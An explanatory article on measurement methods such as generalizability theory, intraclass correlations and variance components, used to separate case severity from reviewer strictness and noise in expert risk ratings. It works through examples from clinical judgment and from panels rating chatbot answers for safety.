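# Separating case severity from reviewer differences in expert safety ratings

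## What goes into an expert's rating of severity or risk?

Hospitals ask nurses and doctors to grade how ill a patient is, and developers of AI systems ask clinicians and other specialists to grade how harmful a model's answer could be. The expert usually gives a number on a short scale, and that number depends on both the seriousness of the case and the expert's rating habits. Researchers in psychology, education and statistics have developed methods for separating the two, based on a simple account of what a rating contains.

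Suppose two experts, or "reviewers", rate the same case for risk on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most serious. The case could be a patient, a written vignette or a chatbot's answer. The first reviewer gives it a 4 and the second gives it a 7. The second reviewer may rate everything higher, or she may worry more about this kind of case, perhaps because she once saw one go badly. She may have read it at the end of a long shift. The two may also have answered different questions, with one rating how likely harm was and the other how bad it would be. Both ratings could also be too low, if the case deserves a 9, for example.

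### The rating equation

The usual way to organise these possibilities is to write the rating as a sum:

*rating = overall mean + case severity + reviewer strictness + reviewer-by-case interaction + occasion variation*

Each term after the first raises or lowers the rating by some number of scale points. The equation is a small version of the model in generalizability theory, the branch of measurement theory that separates several sources of error in a score. *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module by Brennan (1992), applies the model to student essays, in which a score is a grand mean plus uncorrelated effects for the student, the essay prompt, the rater and each combination of them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, by Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), gives a similar equation for the labels people attach to machine-learning data, with one error term for the item, one for the annotator's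 stable tendencies and one for the circumstances of the session.

The overall mean is the average rating over all reviewers and all cases, so it depends on the mix of cases. It will be higher for emergency patients than for people at a routine check-up, and higher for chatbot answers about overdoses than for answers about diet. Case severity is how far above or below that mean a case's average rating would be if every reviewer of the relevant kind rated it. A patient with sepsis would be well above the mean, and one with a sprained ankle well below it. A chatbot answer that tells someone with crushing chest pain to lie down and rest would be far above one that gives slightly dated advice on stretching.

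Strictness is a reviewer's average tendency to rate cases as more serious than other reviewers do. Many measurement texts call this "rater severity", which is easy to confuse with the severity of the case. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the example of a radiation oncologist who consistently outlines a larger treatment volume than a colleague. On a panel that reviews AI answers, a risk-averse physician might rate every answer a point or two worse than the others do.

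The interaction term covers the consistent ways a reviewer rates particular cases differently from colleagues, beyond being stricter or more lenient overall. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, imagine a doctor who sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, because he once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer. His overall average may be similar to other doctors'. Similarly, a toxicologist might rate chatbot answers as her colleagues do, except that she rates answers mentioning a drug dose two points higher.

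Occasion variation is the difference between a reviewer's ratings of the same case at different times. A doctor who is running late might call a pain a muscle strain when he would have ordered tests that morning, and a reviewer might flag a chatbot's answer at nine o'clock but pass the identical answer at five. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* (2025) describes a pilot study in which twenty intensive-care clinicians estimated patients' probability of dying, from 0% to 100%. The study repeated case 3 as case 51 without telling the clinicians, and their second estimates were inconsistent with their first.

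### Why one rating cannot separate the terms

A single rating gives one number for an equation with five unknowns. A second reviewer's rating of the same case adds one number but three more unknowns: her strictness, interaction and occasion terms. The table shows three invented explanations of the ratings of 4 and 7, each with an overall mean of 5.

| Account | Case severity | Reviewer A's departure | Reviewer B's departure | What a large panel would average |
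|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is stricter than A | +0.5 | −1.5 (strictness) | +1.5 (strictness) | 5.5 |
| A underrates this kind of case | +2 | −3 (interaction) | 0 | 7 |
| B had a bad day | −1 | 0 | +3 (occasion) | 4 |

All three rows produce the same pair of ratings, but averaging the pair gives the right answer only in the first row. Subtracting one rating from the other doesn't show how serious the case is either, because the overall mean and the case severity are part of both ratings and cancel out. The remaining gap of 3 is the sum of differences in strictness, interaction and occasion.

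Published examples sometimes attribute a difference between judgments to one source when several could explain it. Dlugos and colleagues retell a story in which two men go to a clinic with the same chest pain; one is told he has strained a muscle and the other is referred for an angiogram. Their review suggests that, if different doctors saw the men, the doctors' differing average tendencies could be the reason. Either doctor's reaction to that particular patient, or the time of day, could also explain the difference. Bloch and Norman (2012), in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*, describe the same problem in physical measurement: two people measure a string with a perfect ruler, one reads 101.0 mm and the other 100.5, and no one can tell from either reading alone how far off it is.

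If two reviewers rate many of the same cases, the difference between their average ratings estimates the difference in their strictness. The remaining disagreement on each case combines the interaction between reviewer and case with variation in a reviewer's ratings from one occasion to another. Separating these requires the same reviewer to rate the same case again. Brennan warns that the last term of his own model is a residual that combines the highest-order interaction with every source of error the study did not record.

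### Level noise, pattern noise and bias

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularised these ideas under other names. In the book, noise means unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be the same. The spread of strictness across reviewers is *level noise*, the spread of the interaction terms is *stable pattern noise*, and the spread of a reviewer's ratings of one case over time is *occasion noise*. The ratings are meant to measure differences in case severity, so those differences don't count as noise.

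If each kind of noise is a standard deviation, the squares add up:

*system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²*

*pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²*

The sums hold because the model treats the terms as uncorrelated. If a panel has level noise of 1 point, stable pattern noise of 1.5 and occasion noise of 0.5, its system noise is the square root of 3.5, or about 1.9 points. Removing every difference in strictness would reduce it only to about 1.6. Pattern noise is usually the larger part of system noise, according to Vasant Dhar's account of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Where that holds, an organisation that corrects for strictness alone leaves most of the noise in place.

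The mapping works only if the statistical model contains all the terms. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes a dataset in which physicians judge whether AI answers to health questions meet written criteria. Physician and criterion together left 81.8% of the variance in the judgments unexplained, and the paper equates that remainder with pattern noise plus occasion noise. But the model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also contains real differences between good and bad answers.

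Writers use the terms for these differences inconsistently. Dhar calls a judge's leniency a bias, which is reasonable for that one judge, but the variation in leniency among a court's judges is level noise. Dlugos and colleagues define pattern noise in a table as the interaction of judge and case, which is the book's meaning, but elsewhere in their text they define it as one person's inconsistency.

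Bias, for a panel, is the average error. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation linking it to noise is "completely trivial" and yet extremely important:

*mean squared error = bias² + noise²*

For one case, each reviewer's error is the difference between the rating and the panel's average plus the difference between that average and the true value. When this sum is squared and averaged over reviewers, the cross term drops out because differences from an average sum to zero. The mean squared error is therefore bias squared plus noise squared. If the case rated 4 and 7 truly deserves an 8, the panel average is 5.5, so bias is −2.5 and its square is 6.25. Each rating is 1.5 from the average, so noise squared is 2.25. The total is 8.5, which is also the average of the two squared errors, 16 and 1. Bias and noise count equally. In an example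 from National Academies slides, estimates with a bias of 3.16 and no noise have the same mean squared error, about 10, as estimates with no bias and noise of 3.16.

### Why a panel can agree and still be wrong

If both reviewers instead give the case a 4, they agree perfectly and noise is zero, but the mean squared error rises from 8.5 to 16. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare this to a team at a shooting arcade whose shots are consistently off target. Wahid and colleagues illustrate it with a clinical example in which three observers outline a tumour and all leave out the same part.

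The rating equation has no separate term for an error that all reviewers share. If every reviewer rates everything two points too low, the overall mean will be two points too low. If they all underrate one type of case, the error becomes part of the case severity term, which is only the average rating that reviewers of this kind would give. Chew and colleagues include a separate term for the difficulty of an item, which pushes labels away from the truth whoever does the labelling. But both that term and the true label belong to the item, so comparing annotators cannot separate them. Separating them requires a reference standard from outside the panel, such as a guideline or a later outcome.

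Averaging nine independent ratings cuts the noise to a third but does not change the bias, so a larger panel does not solve the problem. More careful thought does not necessarily help either. In *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking had a larger mean error on probability problems. Their individual mistakes were small, but they consistently gave too little weight to background rates.

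Noise is easier to find than bias. In a "noise audit", an organisation gives the same realistic cases to interchangeable employees and compares their answers. Nesterak discusses one at an insurance company, where executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10 percent and the audit found a difference of about 55 percent. Kahneman says in the interview that an organisation can run such an audit without knowing the correct answers. Because the audit doesn't compare answers with the correct ones, it cannot by itself detect a bias that everyone shares.

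### Urgency, severity of harm and probability of harm

The equation also assumes that the reviewers answer the same question. Rating forms often use a single score for "risk" or "priority", which can stand for at least three quantities: urgency (how soon someone has to act), severity of harm (how bad the outcome would be if it happened), and probability of harm (how likely it is to happen).

Cases often rate high on severity, probability or urgency but not on all three. Chest pain in a healthy thirty-year-old is probably not a heart attack, but a doctor has to rule one out quickly because it could kill him. A slow-growing tumour may be very likely to do serious harm and still leave weeks to plan treatment. A chatbot answer that recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller would seriously injure a person who followed it, but the probability of that injury depends on who asks and whether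 they check the label.

If the reviewer who gave a 4 was thinking about probability and the one who gave a 7 was thinking about severity of harm, neither is necessarily strict or lenient. They would agree when probability and severity rise together, and disagree on harms that are rare but catastrophic. An analyst would then find a reviewer-by-case interaction caused by the ambiguous rating form. HealthBench, quoted by Borgohain and Mariathas, lists risk tolerance and perceived severity as separate reasons why physicians disagree, and a single score for "risk" would merge them.

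The quantities also differ in how they can be checked. Dlugos and colleagues distinguish predictive judgments, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, such as fitting a prison sentence to a crime. Probability of harm is predictive. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* compares physicians' predictions of which of 827 patients would die in hospital with those of APACHE IV, a formula that computes disease severity and the chance of death from standardised data. The physicians scored 0.68 and the formula 0.83 on a measure of how well predictions separate patients who died from those who survived, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The comparison is not quite fair, because the physicians and the formula had different information, but both sets of predictions can at least be checked against what happened. Severity of harm is partly evaluative, so no later outcome can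 settle whether losing one's sight is worse than losing a leg.

### What percentage agreement leaves out

Many studies report only how often reviewers agreed, but the same agreement rate can reflect different kinds of disagreement. Suppose two reviewers each flag or pass the same ten chatbot answers and agree on six, giving 60% agreement. If the second reviewer flagged all four disputed answers, this suggests that the second reviewer is stricter. If each reviewer flagged two of the four, their flagging rates are identical, so the disagreement must come from interaction or occasion variation.

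A second round of ratings can show whether experts' judgments are stable. Dlugos and colleagues summarise a survey that asked surgeons whether they would operate in 19 test cases. Only 5 cases drew more than 90% agreement. When the surgeons were asked again later, at least a fifth of the responses reversed on 12 of the 19 cases, which suggests that the disagreement did not come only from settled differences of opinion.

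Percentage agreement also rises when most cases fall into one category. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort HealthBench's grading criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. The models agreed 80% of the time, but they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, because most criteria were labelled normative. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible, which gives (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.43. Kappa doesn't show where the disagreement comes from, but the models' separate tallies give some indication. One model labelled 91% of the criteria normative and another 71%, a difference in average tendency much like a difference in strictness.

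The choice of cases also affects the intraclass correlation, which is the share of rating variance due to differences between cases. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, nine experts rated 60 responses from three sources. The intraclass correlation was 0.93 across all 60 responses. It was lower within each source, where the responses were more alike and differences between the experts accounted for more of the variance.

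## How is the variation divided between cases and reviewers?

An analyst cannot separate the terms of the rating equation from one or two ratings, but can estimate how much each term varies when several reviewers rate the same set of cases. The usual framework for this is generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on it in 1963, and Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues gave the full account in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972).

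Older test theory put everything that made a score inaccurate into a single error term. Cronbach and his colleagues instead treated a score as one of many that would have served the same purpose, such as one from another rater or another day. The ideal basis for a decision is the average of all those acceptable scores, which they called the universe score. For a case rated by a panel, the universe score is the overall mean plus the case severity.

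The simplest version applies to a crossed design, in which every reviewer rates every case once:

*rating = overall mean + case severity + reviewer strictness + residual*

This is the earlier rating equation with its last two terms merged, because interaction can't be separated from occasion variation without repeat ratings. It is called a two-way random-effects model, "two-way" because ratings vary by case and by reviewer, and "random-effects" because the cases and reviewers in the study are treated as samples from larger populations. The aim is to estimate how much cases and reviewers vary in those populations. If the terms are uncorrelated, their variances (the variance components) add up to the total variance.

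Reviewers are rarely a random sample, because organisations pick them for their expertise. The psychologist Jane Loevinger raised this objection to test theory in general in 1965. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980*, answer that random selection is not essential, as long as the people in the study could be exchanged for others who might have taken part. By that standard, a few emergency physicians who check chatbot answers can represent other emergency physicians, but probably not toxicologists.

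### A worked example

Suppose three reviewers rate four chatbot answers for risk, from 0 to 10.

| Case | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Case mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Reviewer mean | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The calculation starts with sums of squares, which measure how far the ratings and their averages lie from the overall mean of 5:

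*cases: 3 × [(2 − 5)² + (4 − 5)² + (6 − 5)² + (8 − 5)²] = 60*

*reviewers: 4 × [(4 − 5)² + (5 − 5)² + (6 − 5)²] = 8*

The multipliers are 3 and 4 because each case mean is the average of three ratings and each reviewer mean is the average of four. The squared distances of all twelve ratings from 5 add up to 76, which leaves 76 − 60 − 8 = 8 for the residual. The residual can also be calculated rating by rating. Case A has a mean of 2 and reviewer 1 rates a point below average, so the model predicts that he will give it a 1. He gives it a 2, a residual of +1. Eight of the twelve ratings differ from their predicted values by one point and the other four match, so the squared residuals add up to 8.

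Each mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons behind it. The four cases have 3 degrees of freedom, the three reviewers have 2, and the residual has 3 × 2 = 6.

To estimate the case variance, the analyst subtracts the residual mean square from the mean square for cases, then divides by the number of ratings behind each case's average. The subtraction is needed because the residual would make the four answers' averages differ a little even if all four were equally risky. The analyst estimates the reviewer variance the same way from the mean square for reviewers, dividing by the number of ratings behind each reviewer's average.

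| Source | Mean square | Quantity it estimates | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 / 3 = 20 | residual variance + 3 × case variance | (20 − 1.33) / 3 = 6.22 | 76% |
| Reviewers | 8 / 2 = 4 | residual variance + 4 × reviewer variance | (4 − 1.33) / 4 = 0.67 | 8% |
| Residual | 8 / 6 = 1.33 | residual variance | 1.33 | 16% |

The total variance is 8.22. Taking square roots converts the components to scale points, giving a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for strictness and about 1.2 for the residual. In their book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the first level noise and the second pattern noise. This calculation assumes that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 8 to 9. Models for ordinal ratings, covered later, drop that assumption.

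### Agreement and consistency

Analysts calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC) in two ways. The absolute-agreement ICC counts differences in strictness as error:

*agreement ICC = case / (case + reviewer + residual) = 6.22 / (6.22 + 0.67 + 1.33) = 0.76*

The consistency ICC leaves them out:

*consistency ICC = case / (case + residual) = 6.22 / (6.22 + 1.33) = 0.82*

Shrout and Fleiss (1979) labelled these ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) in *Intraclass Correlations*, and many medical papers still use the labels. In generalizability theory, they are the index of dependability and the generalizability coefficient for a single reviewer.

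The agreement ICC is the relevant one when a fixed threshold triggers action. If a developer blocks any answer that scores 6 or more, it would block only D based on Reviewer 1's scores, but both C and D based on either of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewer 1 gives C a 5 only because he is a point more lenient than average.

If the developer only wants to know which answers to fix first, the consistency ICC is enough, because a reviewer's strictness moves all their ratings up or down together and leaves the order unchanged. In the table, no two reviewers put any pair of cases in opposite orders, although two reviewers gave tied ratings.

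This holds only if the same reviewer, or the same panel, rates every case in the ranking. If reviewer 1 rates C and reviewer 3 rates B, both cases get a 5, although C averages 6 and B averages 4. Shavelson and Webb show that when each case has its own raters, differences in strictness add to the error in a ranking, making it as large as the error in an absolute judgment. Many review teams divide the cases among their reviewers, so they need the agreement ICC even for a ranking.

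The two versions can differ much more than they do here. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, four judges rate six targets, and the agreement ICC is 0.29 while the consistency ICC is 0.71. The mean squares imply that differences between the judges' averages make up about 59% of the variance, which readers couldn't tell from the 0.71 alone. Shrout and Fleiss complain that researchers often don't report which form they used. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the different forms and comparing them. A consistency ICC clearly above the agreement ICC is a sign of systematic differences between raters.

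John Bartko argued in the 1970s that only agreement, not consistency, should count as reliability between raters. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed. If one judge rates every case and a researcher only correlates those ratings with another variable, the judge's strictness doesn't affect the result, and the agreement ICC would understate the ratings' reliability for that purpose.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) shows how much the threshold can matter among AI raters. Lin built 880 raters by combining 11 open language models with different prompts and scoring rules. Each rated 189 interviews, and Lin compared the scores with participants' own answers to a depression questionnaire. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%.

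Two of the models ranked participants about equally well, scoring 0.81 and 0.80 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork. At the questionnaire's usual threshold, one would flag 24% of people and the other would flag 80%. Differences in the average level of raters' ratings explained most of the disagreement at the threshold. Lin removed these differences by taking raters that scored at least 0.70 on the ranking measure and giving each the same number of places to fill, so that only the ranking counted. Pairs of raters still made different choices for 18% of participants.

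### Missing ratings and reviewer roles

The mean-square method needs a complete table, and few organisations can pay every reviewer to rate every case. Suppose reviewer 3 never saw case D. Her average would fall from 6 to 4.67, and she would look more lenient than reviewer 2, whose average is 5. But on the three cases they both rated, she is still stricter, with an average of 4.67 against 4.33. More generally, Shavelson and Webb explain that when the table has gaps, the sums of squares no longer add up and the result depends on which adjustments the analyst makes.

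A mixed-effects model estimates case and reviewer differences together. It is "mixed" because it contains both fixed effects, such as the overall mean, and random effects for cases and reviewers. The model treats the random effects as draws from bell curves centred on zero, and the variances of those curves are the variance components. The software searches for the variances that make the observed ratings most probable, leaving missing ratings out of the calculation. The model accounts for who gave each rating, so a 7 from a lenient reviewer is stronger evidence of a serious case than a 7 from a strict one.

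Analysts usually fit these models by restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. Ordinary maximum likelihood treats the estimated mean as known exactly, which makes the variance estimates too small. REML avoids this by using only differences between ratings that do not depend on the fixed effects. For a single sample, this amounts to dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. On a complete table with no negative estimates, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares, so the example would again produce 6.22, 0.67 and 1.33.

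REML cannot correct for every kind of missing rating. If reviewers skip the answers they find most alarming, the missing ratings differ from the recorded ones in a way that cannot be detected from the data, and the estimates will be biased. The reviewers must also be linked by shared cases, which the next section covers.

The model can also account for a reviewer's role. *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability* (Boscardin, Wijnen-Meijer and ten Cate, 2016) reports on a study of 60 new medical graduates who spent a simulated day on a hospital ward. Three clinicians from a pool of 25 rated each graduate, so for each skill the study had 180 of a possible 1,500 ratings. One clinician acted as the graduate's supervisor, another listened to the whole simulation, and the third saw only the final report. The clinicians rotated through these roles at random.

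Differences between raters made up 19% of the variance in scores for communication with colleagues when the model left out the rater's role, and 15% when it included role as a fixed effect. Clinicians who saw only the final report gave scores about half a point lower on the five-point scale, so part of what looked like personal strictness came from seeing less of the graduate. Adding role reduced the raters' share of the variance from 20% to 18% for teamwork and did not change it for four of the seven skills.

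The same approach works for panels that mix people and AI models. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats the type of rater, human or AI, as fixed, and treats its two human and seven AI raters as samples from larger groups. An analysis of a panel that reviews chatbot answers could likewise treat the reviewers' medical specialty as fixed.

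### What can distort the estimates

The ICC can be low because the cases have similar average ratings, even if the reviewers are good. If we add 3 to every rating of A and 1 to every rating of B in the worked table, and subtract 1 from every rating of C and 3 from every rating of D, all four cases average 5. The reviewers disagree exactly as much as before, and their components are still 0.67 and 1.33. The mean square for cases is now 0, so the case component is (0 − 1.33) / 3 = −0.44, and the ICC drops from 0.76 to zero or below.

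This also happens with real ratings, such as those of the chatbot answers on sedentary work in the previous section. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes it in grant review, where reliability estimated only from proposals of similar quality is often zero, even if it is adequate across all proposals.

Low variation between cases is a particular problem for safety ratings, because most answers from a well-trained model may be acceptable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a consistency coefficient of 0.60 for a safety dimension, the only dimension below 0.80. The paper attributes this to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum, rather than to disagreement among the raters. That is plausible, but the coefficient alone cannot confirm it. Readers also need the variance components,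 because a small residual in scale points would support the explanation and a large one would count against it.

Another problem is that a variance estimate calculated by subtraction can be negative, like the component of −0.44, even though a true variance can't be. Shavelson and Webb give two causes, chance and a model that does not fit the data. Cronbach and his colleagues suggested replacing negative estimates with zero, and researchers still do this, for instance in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring. However, the adjusted estimates are biased. Bayesian methods are an alternative that rules out negative variances from the start.

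A variance estimate of zero can also hide real differences between reviewers. *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication* (Röttele, Schlett and colleagues, 2021) compared how 32 family doctors and 252 of their patients rated the doctors' communication. The variance component for perspective (doctor or patient) was −25.5, which the paper reports as 0%. Yet the two groups differed significantly on all three aspects of communication. Doctors gave higher scores for shared decision-making, and patients gave higher scores for openness and satisfaction. These differences largely cancel when averaged across the three aspects, so they appear instead in the interaction between perspective and aspect, which made up 32.7% of the variance.

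Estimates from a few reviewers are also very imprecise. Shavelson and Webb give a formula for the sampling variance of a component: square each mean square that goes into it, divide by its degrees of freedom, add the results, multiply by 2 and divide by the square of the component's divisor. For the reviewer component in the worked table, this gives:

*2 × (4² / 2 + 1.33² / 6) / 4² = 1.04*

The standard error is the square root, 1.02, which is larger than the estimate of 0.67. Even with thousands of cases, the standard error would be about as large as the component itself, because three reviewers allow only two independent comparisons. The agreement ICC is also uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.98 from Shrout and Fleiss's formula.

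*Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) shows how unstable estimates of reviewer variance can be. Pairs of trained raters scored anaesthesiologists in simulated emergencies. In a group of ten doctors, differences in the raters' strictness made up 0% of the variance on both of the study's measures. In a group of eight doctors, they made up 6.5% of the variance in teamwork scores and 21.7% in technical scores. Two raters are too few to show much about how strictness varies among raters in general. Shavelson and Webb review simulations suggesting that a stable estimate needs at least eight raters when the design has one further source of error.

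The residual needs the most careful interpretation because it includes everything that the design allowed to vary but the model left out. In Röttele and colleagues' study, it made up 46.2% of the variance, and their data are not enough to determine how much of that was error.

When a study's design holds a source of variation constant, that variation can be counted in the case component, which makes the ratings seem more reliable than they are. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance component for survivors was 1.84. The component for the interaction of survivor and interviewer was almost as large, at 1.82, so how anxious a survivor seemed depended heavily on the interviewer. The consistency coefficient for one interviewer and one rater was 0.33.

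If the study had used a single interviewer, nobody could have separated that interaction from real differences between survivors. The apparent survivor component would have been about 1.84 + 1.82 = 3.66, and the coefficient would have doubled to 0.66. A developer runs the same risk by judging how a chatbot handles each question from a panel's ratings of one answer per question. The reviewers might agree closely about the answers they saw, but the chatbot could give a safer or more dangerous answer if asked again.

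## How many reviewers are needed, and which cases must they share?

An organisation can use the variance components from a small study to plan a larger one. Researchers call this a decision study. It requires no new ratings, because the analyst takes the components as given and calculates how reliable the ratings would be with more or fewer reviewers.

When *n* reviewers rate each case independently, averaging their ratings divides the reviewer variance and the residual variance by *n*, because one reviewer's high rating tends to offset another's low one. The case variance stays the same, because all *n* reviewers rate the same case:

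*agreement ICC for n reviewers = case / (case + (reviewer + residual) / n)*

The table uses the components from the earlier worked example, in which three reviewers rated four chatbot answers. The components are 6.22 for cases, 0.67 for reviewers and 1.33 for the residual.

| Reviewers per case | Error variance | Typical error (scale points) | Agreement ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.76 |
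| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

Going from one reviewer to three raises the ICC from 0.76 to 0.90, but going from five to ten adds only 0.03. When a decision depends on a threshold, the error in scale points is more useful than the ICC. Suppose a developer blocks every answer that averages 6 or more, and that errors follow a bell curve. The developer would wrongly block an answer that deserves a 5 about 24% of the time with one reviewer, 11% with three and 6% with five.

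The accuracy of these projections depends on the accuracy of the components used to calculate them. In the worked example, the approximate 95% interval for a single reviewer's ICC ran from 0.24 to 0.98, which becomes 0.61 to almost 1 for five reviewers. The formula also assumes that reviewers work independently. If they discuss a case before scoring it, their errors become correlated and averaging removes less error than the table shows.

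### When more cases cannot replace more reviewers

Sometimes the aim is to measure whoever produced the cases, such as a doctor or a chatbot. Nielsen, Jensen and O'Neill (2015), in *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills*, tested how well nine physicians performed heart ultrasound. Each physician scanned the same three patients, and two cardiologists rated all 27 scans. For an overall score from 1 to 5, reliability was 0.67 with one rater and one patient per physician. It would be 0.79 with either three raters and one patient or one rater and three patients.

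The study's target for a high-stakes exam was a reliability above 0.90, which took four patients and three raters. The study's variance components imply that reliability with a single rater cannot exceed about 0.87, however many patients are added, because a rater who dislikes a physician's scanning style will mark that physician down on every patient.

A detailed checklist worked better than extra raters. It reduced this interaction between physician and rater from 10.1% of the variance to 2.0%, and two patients with one rater then gave a reliability of 0.92. But the physicians were easy to tell apart because they ranged from interns with four hours of training to experienced consultants. The same checklist would probably give lower reliability among qualified cardiologists.

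*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds the same limit in benchmarks scored by AI models. If an AI judge favours one system, adding test questions doesn't remove that preference; only adding judges does. A developer comparing the safety of two chatbots therefore can't make up for having only one reviewer by giving that reviewer 10,000 answers to rate.

### Crossed, nested and overlapping designs

A decision study can use only the components that the original design was able to separate.

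| Design | Who rates what | What the analyst can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Every reviewer rates every case | Case variance, reviewer variance and residual |
| Partly overlapping | Several reviewers rate each case, in changing combinations | The same three, less precisely |
| Reviewers nested in cases | Each case has its own reviewers, who rate nothing else | Case variance, and one total for everything else |
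| Cases nested in reviewers | Each case goes to a single reviewer | Reviewer variance, if assignment is random, and one total for everything else |
| Crossed with repeats | Every reviewer rates every case at least twice | Case, reviewer, interaction and occasion variance |

If each answer in the worked example had its own three reviewers, the analyst would get a single error variance of about 2.00 instead of separate variances of 0.67 and 1.33. The analyst could still calculate the agreement ICC and choose the number of reviewers, but not calculate the consistency ICC, as ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark explain in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*. The team also couldn't tell whether correcting for reviewers' strictness would help.

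Partly overlapping designs are often the best compromise. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, imagine a project with 600 videos of children playing. In a pilot, six assistants each rate 20 randomly chosen videos out of 60, so that two assistants rate every video. This takes 120 ratings, where a crossed design would take 360. The missing ratings cause no bias because the researchers chose them in advance, independently of what the videos show. If the pilot shows that one assistant's ratings are consistent enough, one assistant can rate everything else in the main study.

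When some cases get more reviewers than others, the analyst should divide by the harmonic mean of the numbers of reviewers, not the ordinary mean. If half the cases have one reviewer and half have three, the ordinary mean is 2 but the harmonic mean is 1.5. Dividing by the ordinary mean would understate the error, most of which comes from the cases with a single rating.

### Linking reviewers through shared cases

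Suppose reviewer X averages 8 on one set of chatbot answers and reviewer Y averages 3 on a different set. X may be stricter, or the answers X rated may be more dangerous. We can't tell from the two averages how much of the 5-point gap comes from each.

Now suppose both also rate five anchor cases, and X's ratings exceed Y's by 3, 0, 2, −1 and 1 points. Both reviewers rated the same answers, so the average difference of 1 point estimates the difference in strictness. That leaves 4 points for the difference between the two sets. To put the sets on one scale, the analyst can subtract half a point from X's ratings and add half a point to Y's, which gives averages of 7.5 and 3.5. The equal split is a convention, since the anchors show how far apart the reviewers are but not which of them is closer to the truth.

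Five anchors are too few to estimate the difference in strictness with much confidence. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.58, so their average has a standard error of 1.58 / √5, or 0.71. The 95% interval for the difference in strictness runs from about −1 to 3, so the cases could account for anything from 2 to 6 points. With 20 anchors and the same spread, the interval would shrink to about 0.3 to 1.7. The anchors should also cover the range of cases the team sees. If they are all mild, X's extra point may not apply to the dangerous answers.

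The analyst can also link reviewers indirectly. If X shares cases with W, and W shares cases with Y, the analyst can add X's difference from W to W's difference from Y to estimate X's difference from Y. Each link adds error. With the residual variance of 1.33 from the worked example and five shared cases per link, the standard error is 0.73 for one link and 1.26 for a chain of three.

*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) represents shared cases as a network in which a line joins any two reviewers who have rated the same case. The ratings determine all the differences in strictness if a path of lines connects every reviewer to every other, but not if the network splits into two separate groups. In that case, an analyst could add 2 points to the strictness of everyone in one group, subtract 2 from the severity of all their cases, and predict exactly the same ratings.

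To compare unconnected groups, the analyst must assume, for example, that the groups are equally strict on average or received equally serious cases. Mixed-effects models can conceal this assumption because they treat all reviewers as draws from one bell curve, so the software produces estimates for two unconnected groups without warning. Some panels shift each assessor's scores so that everyone has the same average, which MacKay and colleagues criticise because one assessor's items may really be better than another's. In the example, this shift would give X's and Y's answers the same average and erase the 4 points that are due to the cases.

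Using shared cases to correct for strictness can greatly reduce the number of reviews needed. MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items, each out of 100. With two assessors per item, simple averages missed the true values by about 10 points on average, and reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item. With the correction, two or three were enough. However, the simulation favours the correction because it made strictness vary as much as the items' true values, with a standard deviation of 15 for each. In the worked example, the standard deviations are 0.8 for strictness and 2.5 for cases, so a correction would help less.

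### Sending the hard cases to specialists

Review teams often have good reasons to give certain cases to certain people. A team might send chatbot answers about overdoses to a toxicologist and the rest to a family doctor. If the toxicologist's ratings average 7 and the family doctor's average 4, the overdose answers may be more dangerous, the toxicologist may be stricter, or both may be true.

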